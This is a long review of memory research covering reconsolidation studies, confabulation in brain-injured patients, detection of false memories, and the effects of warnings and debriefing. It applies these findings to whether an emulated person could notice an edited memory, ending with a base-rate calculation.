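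The definition of a strong memory varies just as much. One team gave mice a shock of 0.8 milliamps to create a memory that would be hard to destabilise, while another used two shocks of 0.75 milliamps to create one that would be easy to destabilise. Surprise is even harder to define, because nobody can measure it directly. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a reason why a failed experiment did not meet the necessary conditions. Schroyens and colleagues acknowledge explaining some of their own failures this way.

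Successful experiments often leave other explanations open as well. Elsey reviewed human studies for four signs of reconsolidation. The effect should require both the reminder and the treatment, and disappear if the treatment comes too late. It should be limited to the recalled memory, and appear at a later test but not immediately. In a 2016 review, Hardwicke used a similar list and also checked whether the memory eventually came back.

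None of the 168 human studies in Hardwicke's review met all of his criteria, and only two of the 91 that Elsey and colleagues examined assessed all of theirs. The studies fell short mostly because researchers never ran some of the tests. Both reviews found some studies that contradicted the theory, but the figures don't mean that nearly all of them did. Elsey also warns against treating the criteria as a checklist, since a later study may leave out a control that an earlier one already ran. But a researcher who skips these tests has little basis for attributing memory loss to reconsolidation.

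The published record may also overstate how often the methods work. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of publication bias in research on animals' fear of places where they had received shocks. If laboratories tend to publish their successes and not their failures, the number of successful papers is weak evidence of how reliable the effect is.

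### Erased or out of reach?

Even if every study found that people lost a memory after a reminder and a drug, this would not prove that the memory had been erased. As with misled witnesses, people who fail a memory test may still have the memory but be unable to retrieve it with the cues available.

A reminder and a treatment could block a memory in several ways without damaging it. For example, people and animals may retrieve a memory most easily in the bodily state they were in when it was last active. A rat reminded of a shock around the time it receives a drug may later fail to show fear because the drug has worn off. If so, giving the drug again before the test might bring the fear back.

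Another possibility is that the reminder starts a form of extinction. In most fear experiments, the reminder is the danger signal without the shock, which is also how experimenters teach an animal that a signal has become safe. The treatment might strengthen this new learning, which could then suppress the old fear. Schroyens and colleagues think each of these alternatives explains only some of the results and needs testing as strictly as reconsolidation does.

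The obvious way to test whether a treatment erased a memory is to try to bring it back by waiting, changing the setting or giving another shock. If the memory returns in full, the treatment did not erase it, and Hardwicke and colleagues cite several animal studies in which lost memories did return. A partial return is ambiguous, since the treatment might have damaged part of the memory and left the rest. If nothing returns, the memory may still be there but the right cue may be missing. Kindt and colleagues found that fear did not return even after further shocks, but they wrote that no behavioural test could distinguish erasure from a failure of retrieval.

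Interfering with the brain during the test period can sometimes help show whether a memory was damaged or only suppressed. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* combined a reminder with extinction and found one loss of fear that appeared quickly and another that appeared later. An experiment with 75 adults used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in controlling thoughts and behaviour. The quick loss of fear depended on this area working normally. This suggests that, at least in the short term, people were suppressing a fear memory that still existed. If the memory itself had been damaged, the loss of fear should not have needed continued help from the prefrontal cortex.

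### What could people have noticed?

Most of these studies measured blinks, sweating, finger movements or the number of objects recalled, not whether people noticed a change in their memory. The experimenters generally did not ask whether a memory seemed different from before, and they did not tell people that one of their memories had changed and ask them to identify it. We therefore cannot tell from these findings how often people would suspect this kind of edit, even where the edit succeeded.

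After successful treatment in the propranolol experiments, people still expected a shock when they saw the dangerous picture, but their startle response no longer reflected this. A person could in principle notice such a mismatch, because knowing that something is dangerous but feeling no alarm is a clue that something has changed. But the difference here was in the size of a blink, which the researchers needed electrodes to measure, and people may not have felt it.

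A study of people afraid of spiders suggests that even a larger change can go unnoticed. Forster and colleagues describe work by Soeter and Kindt in which participants said after a successful treatment that they were still afraid of spiders, although their bodies no longer responded with fear. They may have been repeating a long-held belief about themselves without checking it against how they now reacted. Or they may still have felt some fear that the physical measure did not detect.

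Fears fade with time and experience, so people who do notice such a change would not normally suspect a drug, much less interference with a memory. Participants in the propranolol experiments knew they had taken a pill that might be the drug, so they had more reason to be suspicious than the victim of a secret edit would.

The experiment with coloured squares produced a similar mismatch, if the original result was real. The Psychologist reports that everyone in the study by Schiller and colleagues still remembered that one square had come with a shock. Elizabeth Phelps, one of the researchers, stressed that the method did not affect the kind of memory eyewitnesses rely on. An emulated worker whose employer had edited her this way would still remember her manager threatening her, but would no longer tense up when he entered the room. She would know enough to work out that her reaction was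 odd.

Losing the event itself would leave less to notice. When the people who had taken yohimbine failed to recall a picture, it probably felt like ordinary forgetting. But when someone names an object from the wrong list, the answer comes to mind as a memory and may seem as good as the correct ones. Parks and colleagues interviewed their participants at the end, but they report only that the answers revealed nothing that would complicate the results. They don't report whether anyone had doubted an object they recalled.

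Changing a memory through reconsolidation also requires a reminder, which could help people notice the change because they may remember being reminded. Someone who recalled a picture on Tuesday but cannot recall it on Wednesday might remember getting it right the day before and find the sudden loss strange. None of the experiments described here tested this, though it would be fairly simple to ask people on the last day which items they had remembered the day before. A direct write to an emulation would not need a reminder, so the emulation might not have recalled the memory recently enough for its loss to seem sudden.

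## Why do some brain-injured patients believe memories that are false?

The volunteers in these experiments had healthy brains, so even those who accepted a false memory might have rejected it with a better clue or more care. Some people with brain damage seem unable to reject theirs. They describe things that never happened and go on believing them even when doctors and relatives tell them they are wrong. Neurologists use the term confabulation for stating false memories without knowing that they are false.

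### False answers and false beliefs

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman with severe memory loss after an artery burst at the base of her brain. She did not think she was in a hospital. She believed she had several rooms in the building and vividly explained how she had arranged them. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy. All her children were adults, and she got upset when anyone told her so.

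In formal memory tests, however, she invented nothing. When the examiner asked her to recall a list of words she had just learned, she was usually astonished to hear that there had been a list.

A 42-year-old woman in the same study showed almost the opposite pattern. She had become very forgetful after a car hit her, but she knew where she was and soon managed her daily life without help. When she tried to recall the word list, she produced 37 words that were not on it, while healthy people produce about one. Most of these words came from other tests, some taken days earlier. She never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief.

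Her wrong words are an example of provoked confabulation, which occurs when a question makes someone search their memory. The mother's false memories were spontaneous. It is hard to prove that nobody prompted a remark, so Schnider and colleagues counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false memory. A man who said he was about to give a speech to parliament would not count unless he acted on this belief, for example by packing a suitcase.

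Six of the 16 patients, all of whom had severe amnesia, met this standard. These six produced no more false words in the list test than the other ten, and two of them produced a normal number. Acting on false memories therefore does not seem to be just a more severe form of giving wrong answers.

The standard may miss some people who believe their confabulations. One patient invented unrealistic plans for the day whenever someone asked, and the staff could not tell whether she believed them. She never acted on them, but she was paralysed on her left side, which would have made it hard to pack and leave.

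The false memories that patients act on are usually ordinary. Schnider (2003) notes that nearly all of them contain pieces of real events. A dentist kept leaving the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic, and a tax accountant left to catch a taxi to a meeting with the county's financial director. Both mistook the kind of thing they used to do for what they had to do that day.

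Some patients tell stranger stories. One of the 29 amnesic patients in *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) said that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden the day before and that they had tried to kill him because he was a spy. He had much wider mental impairments than most of the other patients.

### Which injuries cause it

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) lists the most common causes of spontaneous confabulation today as head injury, encephalitis and a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery. An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel, and this artery connects the blood supplies of the two frontal lobes. The earliest descriptions were of patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) that mostly affects heavy drinkers.

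Whether patients confabulate depends more on where the damage is than on what caused it. When confabulating patients have a single, clearly defined injury, it involves the rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or an area directly connected to it. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* also links confabulation to this part of the brain. Amnesia without confabulation more often follows damage around the hippocampus, which is further back.

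But many people with damage in the relevant area never confabulate in this way. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, only four of the nine patients with a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery acted on false memories. Schnider doesn't know why the others don't confabulate, and speculates that the critical cells may vary slightly in location from person to person.

Researchers have also looked for a brain network that the various injuries have in common. In *Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* (2024), Bateman, Ferguson and colleagues used brain scans of 1,000 people to find which regions are normally active in step with each of 25 injured spots from published cases. The injuries were in many different places, but all 25 spots were linked to the mammillary bodies, two small structures that Korsakoff syndrome damages. The 25 spots also had stronger links to the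 orbitofrontal cortex than injuries that cause amnesia. An earlier study of 53 amnesia-causing injuries, *A human memory circuit derived from brain lesions causing amnesia*, found that over 95% were linked to a single site in the hippocampus.

This method has been criticized. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel noticed that it had produced similar networks for psychosis, addiction and depression. Bateman and colleagues did find differences between confabulation and other symptoms, which partly answers this criticism, but the details of their map may be wrong.

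### Are patients filling gaps in their memory?

One old explanation is that patients make up stories to avoid the embarrassment of not remembering. To test this, Schnider and colleagues asked 15 questions about people, places and things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", to see who would make up an answer instead of admitting they didn't know. Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and other amnesic patients 1.1, but the differences were not statistically significant.

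Only five spontaneous confabulators took this test. Two answered none of the fake questions, and two answered more than any healthy person did. Gap-filling therefore can't explain every case, though it may contribute to some. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites similar evidence. When researchers ask confabulating patients what they did on 13 March 1985, the patients say they don't know, as most people would.

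Some confabulating patients don't have much trouble storing new information. One woman had suffered a small stroke that cut a connection to the orbitofrontal cortex. She could recognise words she had learned one or two hours earlier and scored normally on demanding recognition tests. But when she saw one word from each of two lists, she could not tell which she had learned first.

### The repeated picture test

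Schnider and colleagues suspected from cases like hers that spontaneous confabulators confuse memories of the past with the present. The researchers devised a way to test this without asking people when they learned something.

In the first run, people see a series of 120 line drawings. Eight drawings appear six times each and the other 72 appear once, so 40 of the 120 are repeats. For each drawing, people say whether they have already seen it. Saying yes to a repeat is a hit, and saying yes to a first appearance is a false positive. The spontaneous confabulators did about as well on this run as the other amnesic patients, and all of them did much better than chance.

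An hour later, people see the same drawings again, with a different eight repeating. The examiner tells them to forget the first run and say yes only to drawings that have already appeared in this one. Every drawing is now familiar, so familiarity no longer helps. People have to sense whether they saw the drawing a few minutes ago or only an hour ago.

The measure of confusion is the increase in false positives relative to hits:

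confusion = (false positives in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false positives in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1)

Suppose a patient has 30 hits and 3 false positives in the first run, then 30 hits and 18 false positives in the second. The score is 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5. A patient with a poor memory who makes the same number of mistakes in both runs would score 0, so the score measures confusion between the runs rather than general forgetfulness.

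Five of the six spontaneous confabulators took this test, and all five scored higher than any of the ten other amnesic patients or the healthy people. The other amnesic patients were no more confused than the healthy people, despite their severe memory loss. Scores on the test did not predict how many false words patients produced when recalling a list.

The separation was less clean in the larger study by Nahum and colleagues. The ten patients who acted on false memories averaged 0.52, and the others averaged 0.18. The reported statistics imply that if you picked one patient at random from each group, the confabulator would have the higher score almost 90% of the time. Schnider acknowledges that the test may work less well among patients with the same disease but varying degrees of memory loss.

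People can also hide their confusion by being cautious. One patient was so wary of the second run that he rejected every drawing. When the examiner explained that spotting real repeats would count too, he made the usual mistakes. His caution had prevented false positives, but he still couldn't tell which drawings he had seen in that run.

The confusion probably arose either because new memories were too weak to compete with old ones or because patients couldn't suppress old memories that no longer applied. Schnider and Radek Ptak tested these explanations in 1999 with four runs of a similar task. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* gives the sample as six spontaneous confabulators and 12 other amnesic patients. If weak new memories were the cause, the confabulators should have missed more repeats than the other patients. Both groups missed about the same number, but the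 confabulators' false positives rose steeply from run to run. This suggests that they failed to suppress the old memories.

### What has stopped working?

According to Schnider, the orbitofrontal cortex filters memories. Any thought can bring back memories, most of which have nothing to do with what is happening now. The filter suppresses the irrelevant ones before they can guide what a person does. Without it, a mother who remembers feeding her baby 30 years ago feels that she has to feed the baby today.

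The filter seems to work quickly. About 200 to 300 milliseconds after a drawing appears in the picture test, healthy people's brains respond differently if it is one they need to reject. Electrical signs of recognition come later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain has sorted a memory before the person is aware of its content. This would explain why patients are so certain, because a memory that gets past the filter already feels current by the time they can think about it. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that the early signal makes a memory feel current.

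Schnider connects the filter with extinction, the kind of learning that made people stop fearing a coloured square when the shocks ended. Monkeys with damage to the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex keep responding to signals that no longer bring a reward. Nahum and colleagues gave patients a similar test, in which they repeatedly saw two faces and predicted which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several trials and then failed to appear, which meant it had moved to the other. Patients who acted on false memories stuck with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients.

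Combined with a delayed recall test, this measure correctly classified all ten confabulators and 89% of the other patients. However, the researchers worked out the rule from these same patients, so it would probably be less accurate with new ones.

Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch think the failure happens at a different point. In their account, people check a memory after retrieving it, partly through a quick feeling that it is right and partly by comparing it with other things they know. A confabulating patient retrieves the wrong memory, and it feels right anyway. If so, patients should make mistakes about anything they have to retrieve in detail, not just their own lives. Studies by this group found that confabulating patients gave more wrong details when telling fairy tales and Bible stories. Schnider's account doesn't easily explain this, because a fairy tale has nothing to do with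 the present.

Problems with self-control and planning, which frontal damage often causes, don't seem to explain spontaneous confabulation, as a simpler version of the checking theory holds. When Schnider and colleagues compared patients with equally severe amnesia, the spontaneous confabulators did no worse than the others on tests of these abilities. Poor source monitoring doesn't seem to be enough either, since some people with poor memory for sources never confabulate.

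Gianfranco Dalla Barba proposes that confabulating patients have lost their sense of personal time and can't relate their thoughts to the true present. If so, they should be wrong about their own past, present and future, but mostly right about impersonal facts. On a questionnaire Dalla Barba designed, the patients in the 2012 study who acted on false memories gave an average of 8.7 false answers to personal questions, compared with 4.5 for the others. Both groups gave few false answers about general knowledge. But the overall difference was no longer significant without the questions about the current time and place, which suggests that those questions accounted for most of the extra errors.

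Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte also argue that false memories of this kind depend on the hippocampus, so people who have lost it should not confabulate. Schnider disputes this, citing patients who confabulated spontaneously despite very extensive damage to the hippocampus.

These theories can be partly reconciled. Schnider regards the filter as compatible with a disorder of personal time, and Gilboa and colleagues have described patients who failed both the picture test and a test of telling similar items apart. Healthy people may well use more than one kind of check. The evidence that some check exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how it works.

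### How long it lasts

About a third of the patients in the two main studies acted on false memories (six of 16 and ten of 29). Both studies selected hospital patients with serious memory loss, so this proportion can't be generalized to all people with brain injuries. Giving false answers is much more common than acting on false memories. All 19 patients who completed Dalla Barba's questionnaire in the 2012 study gave at least one false answer, while healthy people normally give none.

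Spontaneous confabulation usually stops. Schnider's group followed eight patients over five years, and seven stopped confabulating and regained their sense of time and place. Confabulation lasted a few weeks when the damage was limited to the front of the orbitofrontal cortex, and up to 12 months when it extended to the rear of that region and the basal forebrain just behind it. The eighth patient, who had exceptionally large injuries, was still confabulating after more than five years.

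Patients stopped confabulating when they became able to keep the runs of the picture test apart. They could again tell which memories applied to the present, but six of the eight still had amnesia. Other patients have amnesia but never confabulate. Together, these findings are good evidence that remembering and checking memories are separate abilities, and that injury can damage one much more than the other.

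It is less clear whether patients who recover come to see their old confabulations as false. Schnider reports whether they stopped confabulating, but not what they later thought of what they had said. Some will have forgotten their confabulations. Others may still believe them, because patients can remember something they only talked about as if it had happened. A check that starts working again would not necessarily correct false memories that formed while the check was broken.

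Treatment may help patients doubt their false memories. In the trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, patients became more aware of their memory problems and began to question the confabulations they still had. This recovery was partial, since they could suspect that a memory was false without being able to replace it with the true one.

### Losing the ability to notice

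Memory loss isn't enough to cause confabulation, since most patients with severe amnesia don't act on false memories. Something must be stopping them, and healthy people presumably have it too. This mechanism may also depend on brain chemistry. In one experiment, healthy people made more false positives on a very difficult version of the picture test after taking levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

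Patients whose check has failed do not feel that anything is missing. Schnider notes that they often deny having a memory problem, and that someone unaware of their injury might find their account of the day sensible. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* notes that people who confabulate can often reason normally about other subjects. They may even use this ability to defend the false memory.

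A patient in Bern who believed he was in Bordeaux agreed that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but then said, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" Unlike most people in the misinformation experiments, he had noticed that something did not fit, but he trusted his belief over the evidence. Another patient thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, although both regularly visited him in hospital.

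Telling patients the truth is so ineffective that Schnider advises against constantly correcting them. It is easier to persuade the mother that her baby has already eaten than that her baby is over 30. Atlas of Science's *Confabulation what is associated with its rise and fall* reports that patients do not realise they are mistaken even when someone points it out.

Amnesia probably explains some of this resistance. Someone who forgets a conversation within minutes will also forget being corrected, and cannot build up doubts over several days. Five of the six spontaneous confabulators in the 1996 study also did poorly on a test of verbal fluency, so their problems were not limited to memory. The woman with the small stroke is a better example of a patient whose thinking was otherwise intact. Her verbal fluency was normal and she could store new information, although she could not recall it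 normally.

Patients are so few and their injuries so varied that nobody has yet described a person who lost only the ability to check memories. But the cases show that people can lose much of this ability without realising, probably because they would need it to discover the loss. If someone could disable it in an emulation, the emulation might feel just as sure of its memories as before.

Even when intact, Schnider's filter might not catch every false memory. It separates what applies now from what does not, so it might miss a false memory that is only about the distant past. The volunteers who falsely remembered getting lost in a shopping centre as children knew that it wasn't happening during the interview, but that gave them no reason to doubt that it had happened in their childhood.

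## Can people find a false memory once they look for it?

Healthy people can check their memories in ways that confabulating patients cannot, and they do it better once they know something is wrong. In the mall replication, 85% of participants picked out the made-up story when they had to choose one of four. Finding one false memory among a lifetime of memories would be harder. A person's chances would depend on how different false memories feel from true ones and on what help they had.

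### Do false memories feel different?

According to source monitoring theory, people judge whether a memory is real in two ways. The quick way is to go by how it feels. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and details of the setting than memories of imagined ones, so a memory with many of them seems real. The slow way is to check whether the memory fits with everything else the person knows about their past.

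How a memory feels gives some information about whether it is true. People in the mall replication rated their false memories as less clear than their true ones. *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news* reports a similar difference among about 3,700 people who read a mixture of true and made-up stories. Those who remembered at least one of each could say more specifically where they had come across the true ones than the made-up ones.

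However, the two sets of ratings overlapped a great deal. Their averages differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen specificity rating for true stories would be higher than one for made-up stories about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The most believable made-up story, about a contact-tracing app, was also the one the most people falsely remembered. About a quarter said they remembered it, and people rated it about as truthful as the true stories. Only 6% said they remembered a made-up story about chilli peppers.

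Checking several feelings about a memory may not help much more than checking one, because they tend to agree. *Unringing the bell* reports that in the mall replication, people who rated the false event as clear also tended to rate it as easy to bring to mind (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Can anyone else tell?

Other people might do better, since they have no attachment to the memory. Shaw (2020) tested this in *Do False Memories Look Real?* with recordings of eight students from Shaw and Porter's experiment, who had come to falsely remember committing a crime or going through some other upsetting event as teenagers. Each student described one true event and one false one. Observers watched both accounts from one student and said after each whether the event had really happened. They rejected 57% of the false memories in a first study with 124 observers, and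 44% in a second with 82.

Those figures are close to guessing, but they don't include how often observers believed the true accounts. Observers believed 61% of the true memories and 43% of the false ones in the first study, and 63% and 56% in the second. They may therefore have been slightly able to tell the two apart, but not well enough to rely on. When Shaw revealed that one of the two accounts was false and asked which, 65% chose correctly in the first study but only 32% in the second, which is worse than guessing. Some observers in the second study got only the audio or only the video, but Shaw found no clear link between this and their accuracy.

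There were only eight speakers, so the results may depend on how convincing those particular students were. Some of the "false" memories may also have been partly true. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* points out that Shaw and Porter's examples of crimes were things like minor fights. In a large British survey, almost half of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had committed at least one criminal act.

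In some experiments, brain scans show differences linked to how often people choose false details. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024), people watched a 22-minute clip from a burglary film with no dialogue, then heard a spoken summary containing false details. During the final test, stronger activity in visual areas of the brain was associated with choosing fewer false details, and stronger activity in auditory areas with choosing more.

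This worked because people had seen the true details and heard the false ones, and the scans picked up that difference. They would presumably be less useful if the false detail had also been seen, as in an edited photograph. The results are also averages over many answers, so they don't show whether a single memory is true. *False memories in forensic psychology* adds that laboratory work of this kind deals with single details or lists of words, while real cases are far more complex. A review that Shaw cites found no reliable way, in the brain or behaviour, to tell whether a particular memory is true.

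### How much does a warning help?

A warning gives people a reason to check. Blank and Launay sorted the warnings in their 25 studies by how much each one revealed just before the memory test:

| Level | What people learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some details may be wrong | An inexperienced police cadet wrote the report, so parts of it may be inaccurate |
| Presence | Some details are wrong | Some things mentioned in the earlier questions were not in the slides |
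| Opposition | The account gives no correct answers to the test | If you remember an answer from the story, it is wrong |
| Identification | Exactly which detail is wrong | The woman did not have cereal for breakfast |

In experiments that directly compared warned and unwarned people, a warning raised misled people's accuracy from 51.5% to 63.3%. People who had not been misled scored 74.7% without a warning and 71.4% with one, a drop that could be chance. The gap between misled people and those who had not been misled shrank from about 23 percentage points to 8. On Blank and Launay's main measure, which uses odds instead of percentages, the misinformation effect fell to 43% of its usual size.

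Blank and Launay found no reliable difference between warnings at four levels of specificity. There may have been too few experiments to reveal one, since the warnings named the false detail in only two of the papers. Warnings that explained why the researchers had planted false information stood out, because no reliable misinformation effect remained after them. However, these warnings were tested in only three papers, and their advantage was weaker under a stricter analysis.

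People may be better at finding a false memory when they know which of their answers to doubt. In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, Higham, Blank and Luna showed people slides of a murder scene with short written accounts that contained false details. They then told everyone that the accounts had errors. Half of the people also saw each test question in red if the accounts had given false information on that point, and in green if they had not. The general warning alone left a misinformation effect, but adding the colours removed it, along with misled people's overconfidence in their wrong answers.

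The coloured questions also worked in a second experiment, where people had to produce the answers themselves. They could not succeed just by rejecting the wrong option, so many must still have had the original memory.

Higham and colleagues suggest that the general warning did so little because people knew there were errors, but not how many or where. Someone in that position may think of only one answer to a question. With no second answer to contradict it, they assume that the question is unaffected and stop searching their memory. People search harder when they know that an error affects the question they are answering.

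Warnings can also help if they come before the false information. Karanian and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which people who learned that a report might be inaccurate read it more slowly and later made fewer errors. To find out why, they scanned the brains of people listening to the summary of the burglary film. When a false detail came up, people who had been warned showed more activity in areas associated with detecting conflicts and recording where information came from. They also showed less activity in auditory areas throughout the summary, as if they were paying less attention to it.

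All these warnings require somebody to know that a particular source is unreliable, and police and courts often don't. Spearing, Mah and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, therefore tried general education about memory instead. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, describe the instructions as a video about where memories come from and how false ones form. In two experiments with 422 people in total, those who watched it answered 64% and 62% of the misleading questions correctly, compared with 59% and 56% for the others. The benefit was about half that of a direct warning, but people's confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right.

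### Can people unlearn a whole event?

Similar instructions seemed to work well on memories of entire events. *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) used made-up but plausible childhood events, such as running away or being in a car accident. After three interviews, 27% of people had a false memory if the interviewers had been only mildly suggestive, and 56% did if the interviewers had pressed hard. The interviewers then explained that some memories come from photographs or family stories, and that people can remember things that never happened. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, their levels after the first interview, while true memories changed less.

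Many people gave up the memory but still believed the event had happened. About 60% of those who had faced the most suggestive interviews still accepted the event afterwards. A year later, when everyone knew the truth, 5% still had a false memory, and about a quarter either remembered the event or still accepted that it had happened.

Bücken and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They asked people which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, they gave each person a list of five events the person had supposedly confirmed, but the person had actually denied one of them, such as losing their swimming trunks in a pool. After imagining each event, 18% of the 294 participants believed or remembered the one they had denied. The next day, half of the participants learned about false memories and practised working out where memories came from, while the other half learned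 about music and played Tetris. About 25% of each group now believed or remembered the false event, so the training made no difference.

One possible reason is that the false information seemed to come from the participants' own earlier answers, as it did in the choice blindness experiments. The training taught them to watch for outside influences, and there appeared to be none here. Bücken and colleagues also wonder whether the exercises were so easy that they made people overconfident.

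The researchers then revealed that one of the five events was false and asked participants to identify it. Across both groups, 66% chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The other third picked an event they had themselves said was real. The 66% is lower than the 85% in the mall replication, even though most of these people had never accepted the false event. The true events came from a standard list, so they may have been less memorable than the family stories in the mall study. Those who chose wrongly were about as confident as those who chose correctly (5.2 and 5.5 on an eight-point scale).

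### When someone tells them the truth

Researchers who deceive people explain the deception at the end, which is called debriefing. In the mall replication, the interviewer said that the research team had invented the story about getting lost. Before the debriefing, 64 people believed the story without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, only eight people still believed it. The number who remembered it fell only from 17 to 13, but nine of those 13 no longer believed it had happened.

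Three days later, six of the 101 people who answered a survey still remembered getting lost. Only two of the six also believed it had happened, and they seemed to be thinking of another occasion when they may really have got lost. The memories that survived the debriefing tended to be those that people had rated as richer. One participant still felt that the memory was true and thought this was because they had spent so long discussing it, saying "that's probably why my gut feeling is telling me yes".

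A correction may not work unless it names the false detail. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed students a video of a man stealing a wallet, then used leading questions to suggest that he took a camera. Among misled students who chose the camera on the first test, 76% chose it again a week later if they had received no explanation. The figure was 65% for those told in an ordinary debriefing that the study had contained false information, and 18% for those also told that the camera was false.

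The fuller debriefing also explained how memory errors happen, but it did not mention the jacket. Of the misled students who had first said the jacket was red, 74% said so again, compared with 77% of those who had received no explanation. Learning that one of their memories was false, and why, had not helped them find the other false memory.

The explanations in Blank and Launay's analysis may have worked better because they came immediately before the test, when people could use them on each question. Greenspan and Loftus waited a week, and by then the students may have stopped thinking about the warning. The 18% might also partly reflect students remembering the explanation and not the theft itself.

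Corrections that name the falsehood can still have some effect months later. In *Fool Me Twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) followed up 630 people who had read made-up news stories before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum and then learned which ones were false. Six months later, 14% remembered a fake story about illegal campaign posters as a real event, down from 24% the first time. Among 474 new participants, 21% remembered it. However, when the researchers warned both groups that some stories might be fake, the returning participants were not reliably better at identifying this one (66% compared with 62%), and few of them mentioned having seen it in the earlier study.

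Taking part may have made people warier in general. The earlier participants were less likely than newcomers to remember a new fake story (9% compared with 16%), but also less likely to remember a true one about comments by Pope Francis (15% compared with 25%). They remembered another true story, about a memorial in Dublin, as often as newcomers did. With so few stories, it is hard to know how far this wariness extends.

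### Remembering without believing

A non-believed memory is one that a person still has but no longer believes, like Piaget's memory of the kidnapper or the nine people's memories of getting lost. Experimenters have produced such memories in several ways. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, people copied some simple actions and later watched doctored videos that appeared to show them performing others. When they learned which actions had been faked, they stopped believing they had performed them, but something like a memory remained.

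Greenspan and Loftus describe another case, from a study in which people came to remember a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon. After the debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory gave it up, and 38% kept the memory without believing it. One person accepted that the ride must not have happened but added, "I really still have images of the balloon."

Someone who stops believing a false memory has, for practical purposes, largely recovered. People seem to act mainly on what they believe, so someone who knows that their memory of agreeing to a job is false is unlikely to feel bound by the agreement. But if the false memory replaced a true one, they still have to find out what really happened.

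Losing belief in a memory also doesn't prove that the memory was false. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* notes that suggestion can weaken people's belief in true memories as well as false ones, while the recollection stays vivid. A person talked out of a true memory could therefore be left with the same mix of vivid images and disbelief as the man who remembered the kidnapper.

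### How people check a doubtful memory

An obvious way to check a childhood memory is to ask someone who was there. But in the mall replication, 98% of those surveyed said they had not discussed the false event with the relative who had supposedly described it. They may have thought the rules forbade it, since one participant had told her mother that she couldn't wait to talk about the events after the study. If they had felt free to ask, they could have learned from the relative that the story was false.

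Greenspan and Loftus describe a model by Scoboria and Henkel of how people respond when someone tells them a memory is wrong. People weigh how credible the other person is against how strong the memory feels, and they also consider the consequences of disagreeing. A son might tell his mother that she is right about a holiday to avoid an argument, while privately still remembering it his own way. The model therefore distinguishes people who really give up a memory from those who only say they do.

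People can also check a memory for details that don't fit. One participant in the referendum study found the poster story familiar and knew that campaigners had taken down some posters. But they could not remember any connection with American donors, so they worked out that the story was probably false. They doubted they would have thought about it so much if they had come across it in passing.

Trying harder to picture the event is riskier because imagining an event often makes people more confident that it happened, an effect called imagination inflation. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, describe an experiment in which Sharman and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. They had people imagine the event through their own eyes. People more often recall old events as if watching themselves from outside, so this should make the imagined scene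 easier to tell from a real childhood memory. They also asked people how likely such an event was for people in general, which gave them another explanation for its familiarity. The two methods prevented imagination inflation only when used together.

### One edited memory in ten thousand

All these checks take effort, so they are practical only for a few memories. Suppose someone searches 10,000 memories for the one that has been edited, with an 85% chance of flagging it and a 5% chance of flagging each unedited memory. These rates roughly match the mall replication, where 85% of participants chose the false story and the other 15% chose among three true stories, an average of 5% for each.

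There are 9,999 sound memories, so the person would wrongly flag about 500 of them. The chance that any particular flagged memory is the edited one is:

0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.05 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0017

That is about 0.17%, or one in 590. A flagged memory would have at least an even chance of being edited only if the person wrongly flagged no more than about one in 11,800 unedited memories.

The assumed rates are probably generous, because most people in the mall replication had no false memory of getting lost. In Bücken and colleagues' study, 66% identified the false event and the rest picked one of four true events, an average of about 8.6% for each. At those rates, the person would flag about 860 sound memories, and a flagged memory would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being the edited one. Choosing from a short list also differs from judging memories one at a time, so neither calculation is a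 forecast.

The search wouldn't even reveal whether any memory had been edited, because a person would flag about 500 memories without an edit and about 501 with one.

Narrowing the search helps a lot. If the person knew the edit concerned a particular month, and had 100 memories from that month, they would wrongly flag about five. A flagged memory would then have about a 15% chance of being the edited one. The coloured questions in the experiment by Higham and colleagues helped in a similar way, by letting people know where to look.

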